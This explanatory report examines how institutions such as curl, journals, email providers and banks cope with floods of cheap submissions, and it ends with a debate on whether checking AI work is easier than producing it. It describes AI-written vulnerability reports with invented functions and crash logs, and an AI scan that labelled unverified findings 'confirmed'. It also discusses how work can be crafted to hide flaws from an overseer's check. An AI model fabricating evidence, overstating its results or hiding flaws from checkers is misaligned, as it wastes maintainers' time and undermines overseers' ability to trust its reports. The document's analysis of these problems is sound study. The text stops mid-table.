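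In October 2025, arXiv began requiring computer science survey articles to pass peer review before it would post them. Surveys summarize existing research, and Ma notes that generative AI has made papers without new results quick to write. The rule saves moderators from judging each survey but passes the work to referees elsewhere. It also delays good surveys, which are especially useful when a field produces more papers than anyone can read.

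Many journals ask authors to declare their use of AI. *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge* (2025), a study of 5,114 journals and 5.2 million papers, found that such policies had not stopped the growth of AI-assisted writing. Even if every author complied, referees would have just as many papers to read.

### Making papers easier to judge

Bichler and Gopal suggest that reviewers assess a paper's contribution separately from its presentation, and that journals base acceptance only on the contribution. In their model, this commitment becomes more valuable as polishing a paper gets easier, because rewarding polish draws authors' effort away from research. They also warn that a journal can lose its credibility suddenly. If it accepts too many weak papers, good authors value acceptance less and some submit elsewhere, which increases the share of weak papers.

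Ignoring presentation has a drawback too, because a reviewer can still learn something from it about the author's care. It is also hard to do. In an experiment that Bichler and Gopal cite, economists rated working papers higher after language editing. Some of that increase may have been justified, because clear writing makes a contribution easier to understand.

Ma proposes that authors submit a "blueprint" along with their prose. This is a diagram of the paper's claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions, with links showing which parts support or contradict others. Authors already have to work out how these parts fit together, but when they submit only prose, every referee has to reconstruct those connections. With a blueprint, a referee could check one link at a time or share the work with colleagues. The idea comes from mathematics, where people divide long proofs into small steps for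 a computer to check. Outside mathematics, a blueprint can't guarantee that a claim is true.

Suppose a blueprint takes an author ten hours to make and saves each careful reader one hour. With three referees, it takes more time than it saves. It saves time overall only if more than ten people check the paper, which is plausible for an important result but not for most papers. Even when it doesn't save time overall, it would still save time for referees, whose time is scarcer than authors'.

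Ma has built a prototype, but there is no evidence yet that it makes reviewers faster or more accurate. Blueprints also help reviewers judge only whether a paper is valid, not whether it is new or important. A language model could probably produce a neat diagram for a bad paper as easily as it writes the prose. Reviewers would then have to check that each piece of evidence exists and supports the claim, though they would know where to look.

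## What happened when AI began writing software vulnerability reports?

Security teams try to look into every report, even when they expect most of them to be wrong, because a flaw they wrongly dismiss stays in the software until someone else finds it, and that person may be a criminal. A journal's mistaken rejection of a good paper is easier to correct, since the researchers can send the paper to another journal.

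### From report to fix

People who suspect a flaw in curl report it through HackerOne, a website that handles such reports for many organizations. At first only the reporter and the security team can see the report. Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) describes what happens next. Several team members read the code, run whatever the reporter sent to trigger the problem, and ask questions, which takes hours or sometimes days. If the flaw is real, they agree on its severity with the reporter, write a patch and publish an advisory for users. Each confirmed flaw also gets a CVE number, an identifier that security staff worldwide use to look it up.

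The hardest step is often deciding whether a real bug is also a vulnerability, meaning that an attacker could use it to harm someone. In March 2022 a reporter showed that a malicious server could send curl into an endless loop. Stenberg decided that this was only an annoying bug, because any server can already make a transfer last forever by sending its data too slowly. The reporter disagreed. Calling it a vulnerability would have created work for security staff at many companies, who look for copies of curl to update after every curl CVE.

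A single report can matter more than hundreds of others. On September 15, 2026, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported the flaw that led curl to move up its October release. Under rare conditions, a malicious server could run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. Stenberg called it one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time.

### Paying for flaws

A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. The curl project started one in April 2019 and eventually paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or about $1,150 each, which is cheap for expert work. For many years the money came from the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that pays people for finding flaws in widely used free software.

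Bug bounty programs usually charge nothing for a wrong report. A 1 in 200 chance of $1,150 is worth about $6. Few people would spend a week writing a report for that, but it might tempt someone who can produce one in a minute.

From the start, people submitted guesses in the hope of earning a bounty. By the beginning of 2024 the project had received 415 reports, of which 64 described vulnerabilities and 77 ordinary bugs. The other 274 described neither, but the team could usually dismiss them quickly.

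Language models made bad reports take longer to dismiss. On December 28, 2023, someone reported a memory error in curl's WebSocket code. The report was in good English and included a proposed fix. Stenberg read the code three times in 19 minutes and could not find the error. He questioned the reporter, who replied with more made-up claims, and he closed the report that afternoon.

### The year of invented reports

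In earlier years the team had confirmed just over 15% of reports as vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, so the team had to check more than 20 reports to find one vulnerability, up from about seven. In his weekly update of December 20, 2025, Stenberg counted twelve reports on HackerOne that week and no confirmed vulnerabilities.

Many of these reports were AI slop, AI-generated material that looks competent but has little or no substance. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, examines one that named a nonexistent function and included a made-up record of a crash. He doesn't blame AI for the whole decline. Researchers may have found the easiest flaws in the bounty's first five years, and he thought people had also begun to exaggerate more.

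The curl project asked reporters to disclose their use of AI, banned people who sent slop and ridiculed them in public, but the slop kept coming. Most people who report a flaw have never contacted the project before, and many use pseudonyms, so they have little reputation to lose. A banned reporter can also open a new account, much as a spammer can switch to a new address.

Stenberg considered charging a fee for each report. He decided against it because international payments and refunds would create more work, and because a fee would deter some people who had found real flaws. Instead, the project ended the bounty on January 31, 2026. It also moved its reports to GitHub, where it keeps its code, but returned to HackerOne on March 1, partly because the team could not publish rejected reports on GitHub or label them as slop.

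### Better reports, and more of them

The number of reports fell at first, according to Stenberg's weekly update of February 12, 2026, though some slop had already reached the new inbox. Then the reports returned, and they were much better. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop had stopped being a problem since the return to HackerOne, and that almost every report now involved AI. A summary of the post, daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), says that volume had doubled again and that the share of reports that were confirmed was back at 15 to 16%.

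Reports were arriving every 20 hours on average by the time of Stenberg's weekly update of April 18, 2026.

| Per week | Mid-2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 3.5 | 8.4 |
| Share confirmed as vulnerabilities | under 5% | about 15.5% |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities | under 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Other reports | about 3.3 | 7.1 |

The team had about seven times as many vulnerabilities to fix. The confirmed share of reports had tripled, but the number that did not describe a vulnerability had still doubled. Someone had to read those closely too, including the ones that described ordinary bugs.

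The load was also uneven. Eighteen reports arrived within 24 hours, on a public holiday, according to Stenberg's weekly update of May 18, 2026. Two years earlier, the project would have received that many in two months. He wrote that month that his wife had for the first time voiced concern about his working hours.

Pausing the intake of vulnerability reports in July gave curl's maintainers a rest but brought in no money. Customers with paid support were exempt, which gave worried companies a reason to sign up, but none did. Stenberg concluded that commercial users weren't worried. But each company may have left the expense to others, since everyone gets curl's fixes for free. Stenberg also belongs to security teams that did not take a break, and the reports they received hardly slowed down over the summer, so other projects can't count on a quiet August like curl's.

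The pressure on the team returned in the autumn. According to Stenberg's blog, the October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, and by November 17, 2026, the team had confirmed 81 that year. By comparison, the bounty had paid for 87 in almost seven years.

Since October 26, curl has asked people to report less serious flaws in public. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, explains that the team can quickly place over 90% of reports below its two highest severity levels. Volunteers can now help assess these flaws and check the fixes. A public list also lets reporters see whether someone has already found the same flaw. But attackers can read the list too, which gives them more time to exploit each flaw before a fixed version comes out. Stenberg accepted this risk because he saw no other way for the team to cope.

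### Why did Google see the opposite?

Google runs a bug bounty for the free software it releases, including the programming language Go. On October 1, 2026, it stopped accepting vulnerability reports for these products. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, quotes the company's explanation that automated submissions had risen sharply and that "the vast majority" were not valid. Google promised an update in early 2027. The Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded curl's rewards, also paused in 2026.

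The obvious difference is that Google still offered rewards and curl did not. Slop at curl declined soon after the bounty ended and stayed low when the project returned to HackerOne, so the change of website can't explain the improvement. But money can't be the full explanation either, because Ruby, Node and Rails also paid bounties in 2025 and, according to HackerOne's figures, received about as many reports as before while curl's volume rose steeply.

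Better AI tools probably explain why the good reports arrived. Stenberg informally polled other maintainers, and people from more than two dozen projects, including Linux and Firefox, said they were seeing the same trend. These projects probably did not all change their rewards at the same time. But Google's reporters could have used better tools too, so better tools alone don't explain why so many of their reports were still invalid.

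Ending rewards may have changed who sends reports. Someone who wants a reward can run a model on many projects and submit whatever it produces. The people who still write to curl mostly want to help, earn a reputation or demonstrate a product, and they lose something if their reports are wrong. Companies such as Anthropic have also begun searching curl's code themselves.

The two programmes may also be more alike than they seem. Google gave no figures, and it accepts only flaws that meet its criteria. About 85% of the reports that curl received in spring 2026 did not describe vulnerabilities, so a programme that paid only for vulnerabilities could have called those reports invalid. Many of them were still useful to curl because they led to ordinary bug fixes.

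On this evidence, better tools led to the true reports, and ending the bounty probably deterred some of the false ones. The two changes came within about two months of each other, so curl's numbers aren't enough to separate their effects. Monthly figures from a project that kept paying bounties throughout 2026 would be a better test.

### The price of a cheap scan

In his October 2026 talk, Stenberg quoted an example from Contrast Security, which sells security software. An AI scan of a company's 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes each, one engineer would need 1,780 hours to check them, which is most of a working year. Contrast Security puts the labour at $128,000, or about $72 an hour.

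| | Whole scan | Per finding |
|---|---|---|
| Producing the findings | $315 | 9 cents |
| Checking them | $128,000 | $36 |

Checking a finding therefore costs about 400 times as much as producing one. The 30 minutes is an assumption, and it is low by curl's standards. Contrast Security also sells a product, so it has a reason to make unsorted findings look expensive.

The example leaves out how many findings were real, so it doesn't show that the scan was a bad purchase. If 10% were real, the company would have found 356 flaws for about $360 each, less than a third of what curl's bounty paid per vulnerability. If 1% were, each would have cost about $3,600. A company that scans its own code can weigh these costs and stop when they get too high. But an outsider who scans someone else's code pays only the $315 and leaves the maintainers to check the findings.

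The company could save money by checking only the 1,000 findings that the scan rated highly severe, which would take 500 hours. That works only if the ratings are reliable, and curl's experience suggests they may not be.

| Scan of curl in 2026 | Findings | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos model, May | 5 | 1 |
| Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, June | 22 | 1 |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner, November | 45 | 5 |

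The Mythos report described all five of its findings as "confirmed". The curl team spent several hours on them and concluded that three were behaviour already described in curl's documentation and one was an ordinary bug. The Trail of Bits row comes from Stenberg's weekly update of June 12, 2026, when the team had just received the list. The 22 issues on it included minor ones.

curl had asked to join OSS Scanner, a free service that searches important software for flaws. The service's first email to the project listed 45 vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the team confirmed five and classed another 36 as ordinary bugs. These scans were still valuable. The Mythos report also contained about 20 bugs with barely any false alarms, and Tong had used OSS Scanner to find the serious flaw in September.

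### When the reports are true

Some critics of AI have told Stenberg to ignore reports written with its help. He replied in *ignore the slop* (2026) that most of them are accurate, though much too wordy, and that ignoring a real flaw makes users less safe. He no longer calls them slop. A filter that rejected AI-written text would now throw away most of the useful reports.

Duplicate reports add to the work. People run similar tools on the same code, so several may report the same flaw within days of each other. Unlike copies of a spam message, two reports of one flaw may have almost no sentences in common, so someone has to understand both before closing one as a duplicate.

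Stenberg says that fixing a flaw is usually quick once the team has confirmed it. But reporters rarely include a fix, and a hurried one can miss a similar mistake nearby. As soon as curl publishes its fixes, many people use AI to search them for anything the team missed, which sometimes leads to new reports.

Users then have to install the new version themselves. In 2026 a large US power infrastructure company asked the curl project to update a copy of the curl library that a scanner had marked as vulnerable. The project had to refuse because thousands of Windows programs use the library, many install their own copies, and only whoever built that copy could safely replace it. The company first had to work out which program the copy belonged to.

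Other software makers have also been fixing many more flaws. Stenberg's slides for spring 2026 list 271 vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox, 127 in Chrome (up from 30) and at least 52 in Apple's products (up from 20). Customers remain at risk until they install the updates.

The staff of the US government's National Vulnerability Database have trouble keeping up too. They add severity scores and lists of affected products to published CVEs, and many companies rely on this information to decide what to update first. They fell behind in early 2024, and in April 2026 they stopped trying to analyse every new entry and gave priority to flaws that attackers were already using and to software that matters most to the government. A small company that uses less prominent software may now have to judge for itself how severe that software's flaws are.

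### Will the supply of flaws run out?

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and Willy Tarreau, the lead developer of the web traffic software HAProxy, are more hopeful. They argue that old code contains a limited number of flaws, so reports should decline as developers fix them. Attackers could have found these flaws with the same tools. Stenberg also expects reports to slow down eventually.

How long this takes depends on how fast developers add new flaws. Suppose a program has 200 hidden flaws and its developers fix two a week, close to curl's rate in 2026. If they add a new flaw every two weeks, they will need about two and a half years to clear the backlog. If AI helps them write code faster and they add two flaws a week, they will never clear it.

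Duplicates could help test the hopeful view. Suppose two researchers search independently and find 20 flaws each. If ten are the same, each researcher found half of the other's flaws, which suggests there are about 40 in total. If they share only one, the estimate is about 400. A rising share of duplicates would therefore be a good sign. But researchers who use the same model will tend to find the same flaws and miss the same ones, so the estimate would be too low.

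If developers are clearing the backlog, newly reported flaws should increasingly come from recent code. Each scan with a stronger model should also find fewer serious flaws than the last.

The evidence from curl is mixed. In May Stenberg wrote that new bugs were slowly becoming harder to find, and in October he wrote that new vulnerabilities tended to be less serious. But one of the most serious in years had been found in September, and he expected no let-up for at least several months.

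### Which remedies help?

Many projects ask for a reproducer, a small program or script that triggers the flaw. Reproducers are a good defence against invented flaws, because the team can run them, but they do much less to separate vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs. Anthropic sent reproducers with its 45 findings, but 40 of the findings didn't qualify as vulnerabilities. AI models often combine curl's options in ways that no real application would, and the resulting misbehaviour is easy to reproduce but harmless.

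A reporter can also supply a patch. Stenberg says that even an imperfect one helps the team understand the problem. curl runs about 200 automated checks on proposed code changes, so nobody has to look at a change until it passes, and he had seen no slop problem with these changes. Google takes a similar approach by directing researchers to a separate programme that pays for security improvements. But some people can find a flaw they can't fix, and a project that refused their reports would leave its users exposed.

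curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* asks for short explanations in the reporter's own words. Writing one takes a few minutes and can save the team much longer. It also forces reporters to check that they understand the problem, unless they have a model write the explanation as well.

The team could also classify fewer bugs as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg intends to reject more reports of bugs that could never hurt a real user. The team can't dismiss every minor one, because a reporter can appeal and someone else may then issue the CVE. One reporter appealed over a bug that affected only web addresses starting with a dot, which the internet's naming system doesn't allow. The appeal reached curl in February 2026, and Stenberg explained the decision three times before MITRE, which handled the dispute, agreed with him in June.

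Ending bounties discourages people who send reports only for the money, but a report of a real vulnerability still takes as much work to handle. It may also drive away skilled researchers who need the income. curl confirmed far more vulnerabilities after its bounty ended than before, so any loss from researchers leaving was small compared with the gain from better tools. A project that gets less attention from AI companies might lose more.

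More money for maintainers would help with both true and false reports, because it would pay for more people to assess the reports and fix the bugs. But it is hard to get anyone to pay before something goes wrong. Stenberg admits he is jealous of projects that once shipped a disastrous bug, because some of them then received enough money to hire several full-time engineers.

AI could also do some of the sorting. Matching duplicates is a promising start, because a person can quickly confirm a suggested match. Judging severity is riskier. In his October slides, Stenberg described AI as great at finding bugs but "still weak at understanding security context", which is what the team spends most of its time on. If a model wrongly dismissed one real vulnerability in 20, curl would have missed about four of the 81 it had confirmed by mid-November, possibly including the one from September. The team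 could avoid this by using the model only to choose which reports to read first, but it would still have to read them all.

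## Why did some institutions cope and others not?

Email stayed usable and counterfeit banknotes stayed rare, while suspected paper-mill articles kept multiplying. The curl project got rid of most invented vulnerability reports, then struggled with accurate ones. The table compares the four surges of false items.

| | Email spam | Counterfeit notes | Paper mills | Invented reports to curl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
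| Cost of a fake | Under $80 per million sent | Up to $9.30 for a fake $20 note | Low, because mills reuse text and images | Minutes with a language model |
| Cost of a check | A fraction of a second of computing | Seconds at a counter | Hours per referee, usually without the raw data | Hours, sometimes days |
| Who pays for the check | Mail provider | Person accepting the note | Unpaid referees | A team of seven |
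| Who loses from a miss | Recipient | Person accepting the note | Readers, patients, honest rivals | curl's users |
| Certificate | Signature, which proves only the domain | Security features | Rarely | Sometimes a reproducer |
| Can one check serve many items? | Yes | No, each note needs a look | Partly, through shared images and phrases | Rarely |
| Can anyone identify and punish producers? | Rarely, but providers can block their machines | Often, through the police | Seldom | No, a banned reporter can open a new account |
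| Can anyone remove the reward? | Partly, through sellers' banks | No, a fake that passes is worth its face value | Mainly employers | Yes, curl ended its bounty |
| Outcome | 45% of mail in 2025, mostly kept out of inboxes | 14 fakes found per million euro notes in 2025 | Suspected papers double every 1.5 years | Slop had largely stopped by spring 2026 |

### Five possible explanations

One explanation is that the institutions that coped had **quick or reusable checks**. This fits email and money well, since a provider can remove a million copies of a message after a hundred people report it, and a cashier needs only seconds to check a note. It also fits journals, which did badly and whose checks take hours. But curl counts against it, because invented reports dried up there even though checking still took hours. A quick check also has to test the right thing, and a search for tortured phrases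 misses text that a language model has reworded.

**Checkers who bear the loss** from a mistake have a reason to try harder, but this helps only if extra effort makes their checking more accurate. Cashiers have that reason, unlike Hindawi, which earned a fee for each paper. American merchants in the 1850s had it too, but fakes were still common. curl's team checks every report closely, even though it loses little directly when it misses a flaw.

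**Producers who must supply evidence** should find it harder to send fakes. Canada's multicoloured notes are the best example. Email suggests that this requirement isn't necessary, since Hotmail kept Storm's pharmacy spam out of its inboxes years before Google and Yahoo made bulk senders authenticate their mail. Evidence may also not be enough. Public health data let a referee repeat an analysis but don't show how many other analyses the author tried, and most of the findings that reached curl with reproducers in November 2026 were not vulnerabilities.

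**Action against the reward** worked quickly at curl, though better AI tools arrived at about the same time. Some sellers of pirated software also went out of business when they lost their banks. Counterfeiting is the exception, because fakes are rare even though the reward for passing one remains. Paper mills are not a good test, because many researchers in China still needed papers for promotion after the country moved against cash bonuses.

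**Honest checkers** were lacking only in the paper-mill case, where a few of PLOS ONE's editors handled almost a third of its retracted papers. None of the four institutions coped while producers controlled its checkers, so honesty may well be necessary. It isn't sufficient, because curl's team was overwhelmed even though nobody doubts its honesty.

None of the five helps much with a flood of genuine items. Each real vulnerability in curl needed a fix, regardless of who reported it or what evidence they provided.

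### Why four cases are not enough

The table has eight possible causes and only four outcomes, so many explanations fit equally well. The report also covers only cases that somebody documented. A mailing list or small journal that closed because it received too much junk probably left few records, so institutions large enough to survive are likely to be over-represented.

The outcomes aren't comparable either, because spam is measured as a share of email traffic, counterfeit money as a rate per million notes, and paper-mill output by a doubling time that depends on how hard people search. None of these measures includes fakes that nobody noticed. The verdict also depends on when it is made. Someone judging email at the peak of spam in 2009 might have expected it to fail, and journals could be at a similar stage now.

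Most institutions also tried several remedies at once, as the United States did with its uniform currency and the Secret Service, which makes it hard to tell how much each remedy helped. Comparisons within a single case, such as the one between Canada's denominations, are therefore more informative than comparisons between cases. Testing the explanations on a case that wasn't used to form them is another safeguard.

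### A fifth case: reports of suspicious transactions

Banks in most countries must tell a government agency when they suspect a customer of money laundering, which means disguising where criminal money came from. Investigators then decide which reports to pursue.

Unlike spammers, the senders are regulated companies with known addresses. Ten of them filed about 45% of American reports in fiscal year 2024, according to *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025) by FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that collects the reports. The reports also take a lot of work to produce, even at FinCEN's own estimate of about two hours each. A survey by the Bank Policy Institute, described by Consumer Finance Monitor, put the average at 21.41 hours, ten times as long, but the institute lobbies for large banks and has a reason to stress the burden.

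The number of reports has grown anyway. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. German banks and other businesses filed 374,693 in 2025, 41% more than in 2024 (Boffa, *Reports of suspicion surge by 40% in Germany*, 2026). The Dutch total rose from 2.3 million in 2023 to almost 3.5 million in 2024 (AML Intelligence, *Number of STRs in Netherlands surges in 2024*, 2025), though the Dutch ask for "unusual" transactions, which need not be suspicious. But Britain's total fell 0.6%, to 866,616 (Insolvency Practitioners Association, *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance*, 2026).

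### The "crying wolf" model

Why would honest companies send so many expensive reports? The economist Előd Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, points to the penalties. A bank pays a fine if it fails to report a transaction that later turns out to be laundering. It pays no fine for reporting an innocent customer. Since the bank can never be certain, it reports even a transaction that looks normal if:

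chance of laundering × chance that the government uncovers it × fine > cost of a report

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of a bank's 10,000 transactions are money laundering. When the bank examines them, 90% of the laundering transactions and 10% of the legitimate ones look suspicious. In the model, the government sees only whether the bank filed a report, and it chooses how much to investigate.

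| | Bank reports only what looks suspicious | Bank reports everything |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 1,080 | 10,000 |
| Share of reports that are laundering | 8.3% | 1% |
| Transactions investigated | 892 | 892 |
| Laundering uncovered | 67 | 9 |

The government does the same number of investigations in both columns. In the left-hand column it investigates 74% of the reports and 1% of everything else. In the right-hand column the reports are uninformative, so it might as well choose at random.

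The size of the fine determines what the bank does. Suppose examining a transaction costs the bank $3.60 and filing a report costs $50. If the fine is below $100,000, the bank saves money by not examining anything. If it is above about $4.5 million, the bank reports everything. Only a fine between those amounts produces useful reports.

Now suppose software cuts the cost of a report to 40 cents. No fine works any more, because the bank doesn't examine transactions if the fine is below $40,000 and reports them all if it is higher. Takáts warned that technology could have this effect. He recommended lower fines and a fee for each report, which the government could pay back to the banking industry as a whole.

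American data from the time fit the model. FinCEN's fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004, and banks filed more reports each year, but prosecutions for money laundering had peaked in 1999. This is weak evidence, because prosecutors may have had other reasons to bring fewer cases.

Two Italian studies reached different conclusions. *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?* (Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) used data from 2009 to 2012, after Italy had told banks to rely more on their own judgement. It concluded that false alarms had probably increased and misses had fallen, though it inferred the fall in misses from a model. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that regulators inspected in 2012 and 2013 with banks they did not. Inspections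 led to more reports, including high-quality ones, especially when regulators took action afterwards. Both results are compatible with Takáts's model, in which pressure improves reporting up to a point, since the inspected banks may have been reporting too little beforehand.

### What do investigators use?

Few reports lead to a visible response. The American banks surveyed for the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* reviewed about 16 million automatic alerts in 2017 and filed 640,000 reports. Among banks that kept records, investigators followed up on a median of 4% of reports.

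That figure understates their use, because investigators can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. Officials ran 63.9 million searches in fiscal year 2025. In 88.6% of the cases that the US tax agency's criminal investigators opened that year, the main subject appeared in at least one filing under the bank reporting laws, but only 11.7% of the cases began with such a filing. The reports seem more useful for building a case than for starting one.

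In Takáts's model, the government uses a report only to decide where to look, so a useless report makes the others less valuable. But in a searchable database, a report can go unread for years until someone searches for a name in it, so nobody has to read all 4.8 million reports.

Even so, investigators may need only a small part of the collection. FinCEN lists five FBI programmes whose subjects appeared in about 20,000 suspicious activity reports in 2025, or 0.4% of the total, though other agencies use the reports too. Banks must also report every cash transaction above $10,000, suspicious or not. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that in 2023 law enforcement agencies accessed less than 3% of the cash reports filed over a decade. Few agencies track whether the cash reports lead to convictions.

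FinCEN surveyed its users and found that 91% considered the data valuable, but it warns that low response rates may limit what the survey can show. The Cato Institute (2026) objects that people who get information for free will naturally say they value it.

The German figures are just as hard to interpret. Germany's agency received a record number of reports in 2025 but sent far fewer analyses to law enforcement. That could be a sign of dilution, but the agency was also trying to be more selective, and PayTechLaw's *FIU Annual Report 2025* notes that it took a record number of urgent measures.

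### How do the explanations fare?

Banks' reports are the clearest evidence against simply making checkers bear the loss from a miss. Banks are fined heavily for misses but lose much less from false alarms, so they pass their doubts on to the government. Cashiers lose money from both kinds of error, because refusing a genuine note loses them a sale.

Evidence and honesty don't prevent the flood either, since banks are mostly honest and put many hours into their reports. Quick checks help more. A full investigation is expensive, but a search by name is quick, which probably explains why the system remains useful at such volumes.

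Banks file unnecessary reports to protect themselves from fines, and regulators have only begun to reduce this incentive. In April 2026 FinCEN (2026) proposed rules that would judge banks' anti-money-laundering programmes more by their results. Treasury officials complained that the current system too often measures success by the volume of procedures and reports, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN's Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026). The rules were still a proposal in late October, and *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) describes a debate over whether they would make supervision smarter or weaker.

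If the rules take effect and banks keep filing just as many doubtful reports, that will be evidence against the reward explanation. AI may complicate the test, because Thomson Reuters expects AI agents to cause a surge in reports over the next two to four years, as we would expect from the 40-cent example.

### Coping at whose expense?

How well an institution copes depends on both how many fakes get through and how many honest people it turns away, delays or burdens. A journal could stop every paper mill by rejecting every paper, but it would also turn away every honest researcher.

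Modern banknotes do best by this standard. Better security features add a few cents to the cost of a note, and people with genuine money rarely have trouble spending it. Large email providers also serve their own customers well, but people who run their own servers can find their messages blocked through no fault of their own. Hindawi's mass retractions could catch honest authors too. When curl ended its bounty, skilled researchers lost income as well as people sending slop.

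Bank reporting burdens banks and innocent customers. The banks in the 2017 survey employed more than 14,000 people and spent about $2.4 billion on compliance. Takáts mentions that one bank report wrongly flagged Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate, for money laundering. Virus Bulletin's tests count the legitimate emails that each filter blocks, but it is much harder to find out how many good papers and reports of real software flaws are wrongly rejected, or how many innocent bank customers are wrongly reported.

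## Is checking easier than producing?

In the cases so far, checking work is sometimes easier than producing it and sometimes harder. A cashier needs seconds to check a note that took skill and equipment to forge, but curl's team can spend hours on a vulnerability report that took a minute to generate. If checking an AI system's work takes only a fraction of the effort of doing it, as many people assume, people could supervise systems that work much faster than they do.

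### A sudoku and its solution

Solving a hard sudoku can take an hour. Anyone can check a filled grid in a minute or two, however hard the puzzle was, by confirming that the printed clues are still in place and that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9.

Problems like this belong to a class that computer scientists call NP. It consists of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly. "Does this puzzle have a solution?" is one such question, and a filled grid is the certificate. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Another class, P, contains the questions that a computer can answer quickly without a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that some questions in NP are not in P, which would mean that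 those questions are harder to solve than to check, but nobody has proved or disproved this.

Even a proof that P and NP differ would not show that checking is easier in general, because NP by definition includes only questions whose certificates are easy to check. Someone who is told that a puzzle has a solution, but isn't given the filled grid, may have to solve the puzzle to find out whether that is true. Confirming that a puzzle has no solution can be even harder. One filled grid proves that a solution exists, but nobody knows of an equally short proof for every large puzzle that has none.

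Producing is sometimes easier than checking. Anyone can multiply two prime numbers, such as 89 and 97, to get 8,633. Someone given only 8,633 who wants to check that it is the product of two primes has to try dividing it by 2, 3, 5 and so on, and won't find a factor until 89, the 24th prime. If the sender also supplies the two factors, the check takes one multiplication and a few small divisions to confirm that both are prime. For a 600-digit product, the multiplication still takes a fraction of a second, but finding the factors is so hard that much of the internet's encryption has relied on that difficulty.

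### The dispute over AI's work

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) takes the optimistic view that many tasks are far easier to check than to do. It takes a team of engineers years to write the code behind Instagram, but any user can quickly see whether the site works. He accepts that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and that a new diet takes seconds to propose but years to test. Preparation can make checking easier, for example when a teacher writes an answer key or a programmer writes a good set of tests.

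Wei concludes from this that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it, which he calls verifier's law. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and learns from the score each one gets. This works best when people agree on what a good answer is, a computer can score many answers within seconds, and the scores closely track quality and rank answers instead of only passing or failing them. Wei expects AI to solve every solvable problem of this kind within a few years.

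Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, also thinks that evaluation is usually easier. Reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with a small fraction of the effort it took to commit. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replies that people mostly outsource work whose results they can judge, so everyday experience is a biased sample. His counterexample is that anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop.

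Christiano answers that nobody has to accept a program they can't judge. They can send it back and ask for one that obviously stops, just as someone who ordered a pile of sand more than six inches tall can reject a borderline pile and ask for a taller one.

Wentworth worries mainly about flaws that someone has hidden or that nobody thinks to look for. A producer who wants to pass the check can search for work that looks obviously fine but isn't, and has to hide only one of the many possible flaws the checker must guard against. Honest sellers can also do well with bad products if buyers don't know what to look for. Wentworth's example is the single-hose portable air conditioner. It blows hot air out of the window, which draws warm outside air into the home, but customers feel the cold air in front of the machine and are satisfied.

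Christiano agrees that finding a hidden flaw can be very hard, but argues that confirming one is usually easy once somebody has pointed it out. He concludes that people could use some AI systems to find flaws in the work of other systems. He asked for an example of a software vulnerability that people would struggle to confirm even after an explanation. Wentworth replied that people would rarely notice such examples, so not having seen any is weak evidence against them. Christiano suggested looking for flaws that take one hour to confirm, then ten, then a hundred, and pointed out that anyone who doubts a vulnerability can be shown a working attack.

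Part of the disagreement arises because Christiano's examples mostly compare checking with doing the work well, while Wentworth's mostly compare it with making something that passes for good work. A day of refereeing is much less work than a year of honest research, but much more than the few minutes it takes to invent the results. In a flood, the production effort being measured is the effort of faking the work.

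They also have different standards in mind. Christiano thinks delegation is useful if the overseer has a meaningful chance of catching bad work. That standard is reasonable when the overseer can stop using a system that gets caught, but it is less reassuring if a single missed flaw could do irreversible harm.

### Code, a research plan and a news article

Code supports Christiano's view better than most kinds of work do, because people can run it. A reproducer shows that a program misbehaves. But curl's maintainers still spend hours deciding whether the misbehaviour could hurt anyone, so confirming a flaw is not as easy as he suggests. Showing that a program has no flaws is much harder. Tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of, and Wei's Instagram user can see that the photos load but not whether the site leaks passwords. A team that keeps finding and fixing flaws never learns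 whether it has found the last one.

Judging a research plan is easier than carrying it out, but may be much harder than writing it. Suppose an AI system writes 20 plans for a dollar, and an expert needs an hour to read each one. After 20 hours the expert can discard the plans with obvious mistakes. If ten remain and each needs a two-week pilot study, the expert will need another 20 weeks to find out which ones work. The expert could follow Christiano's advice and ask for plans whose first step gives a clear result within days. That would help, but would also exclude some good ideas that take years to produce results.

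A news article falls in between. A reader can look up a public statistic in a minute, but may have no way to confirm what an unnamed official said in a private meeting.

### What does it cost to check an article?

*VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the cost for deliberately false or misleading articles. Seven language models wrote the articles on subjects such as health, politics and finance. An AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then searched the web to check the claims in each article.

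| Model that wrote the article | Writing (cents) | Checking (cents) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
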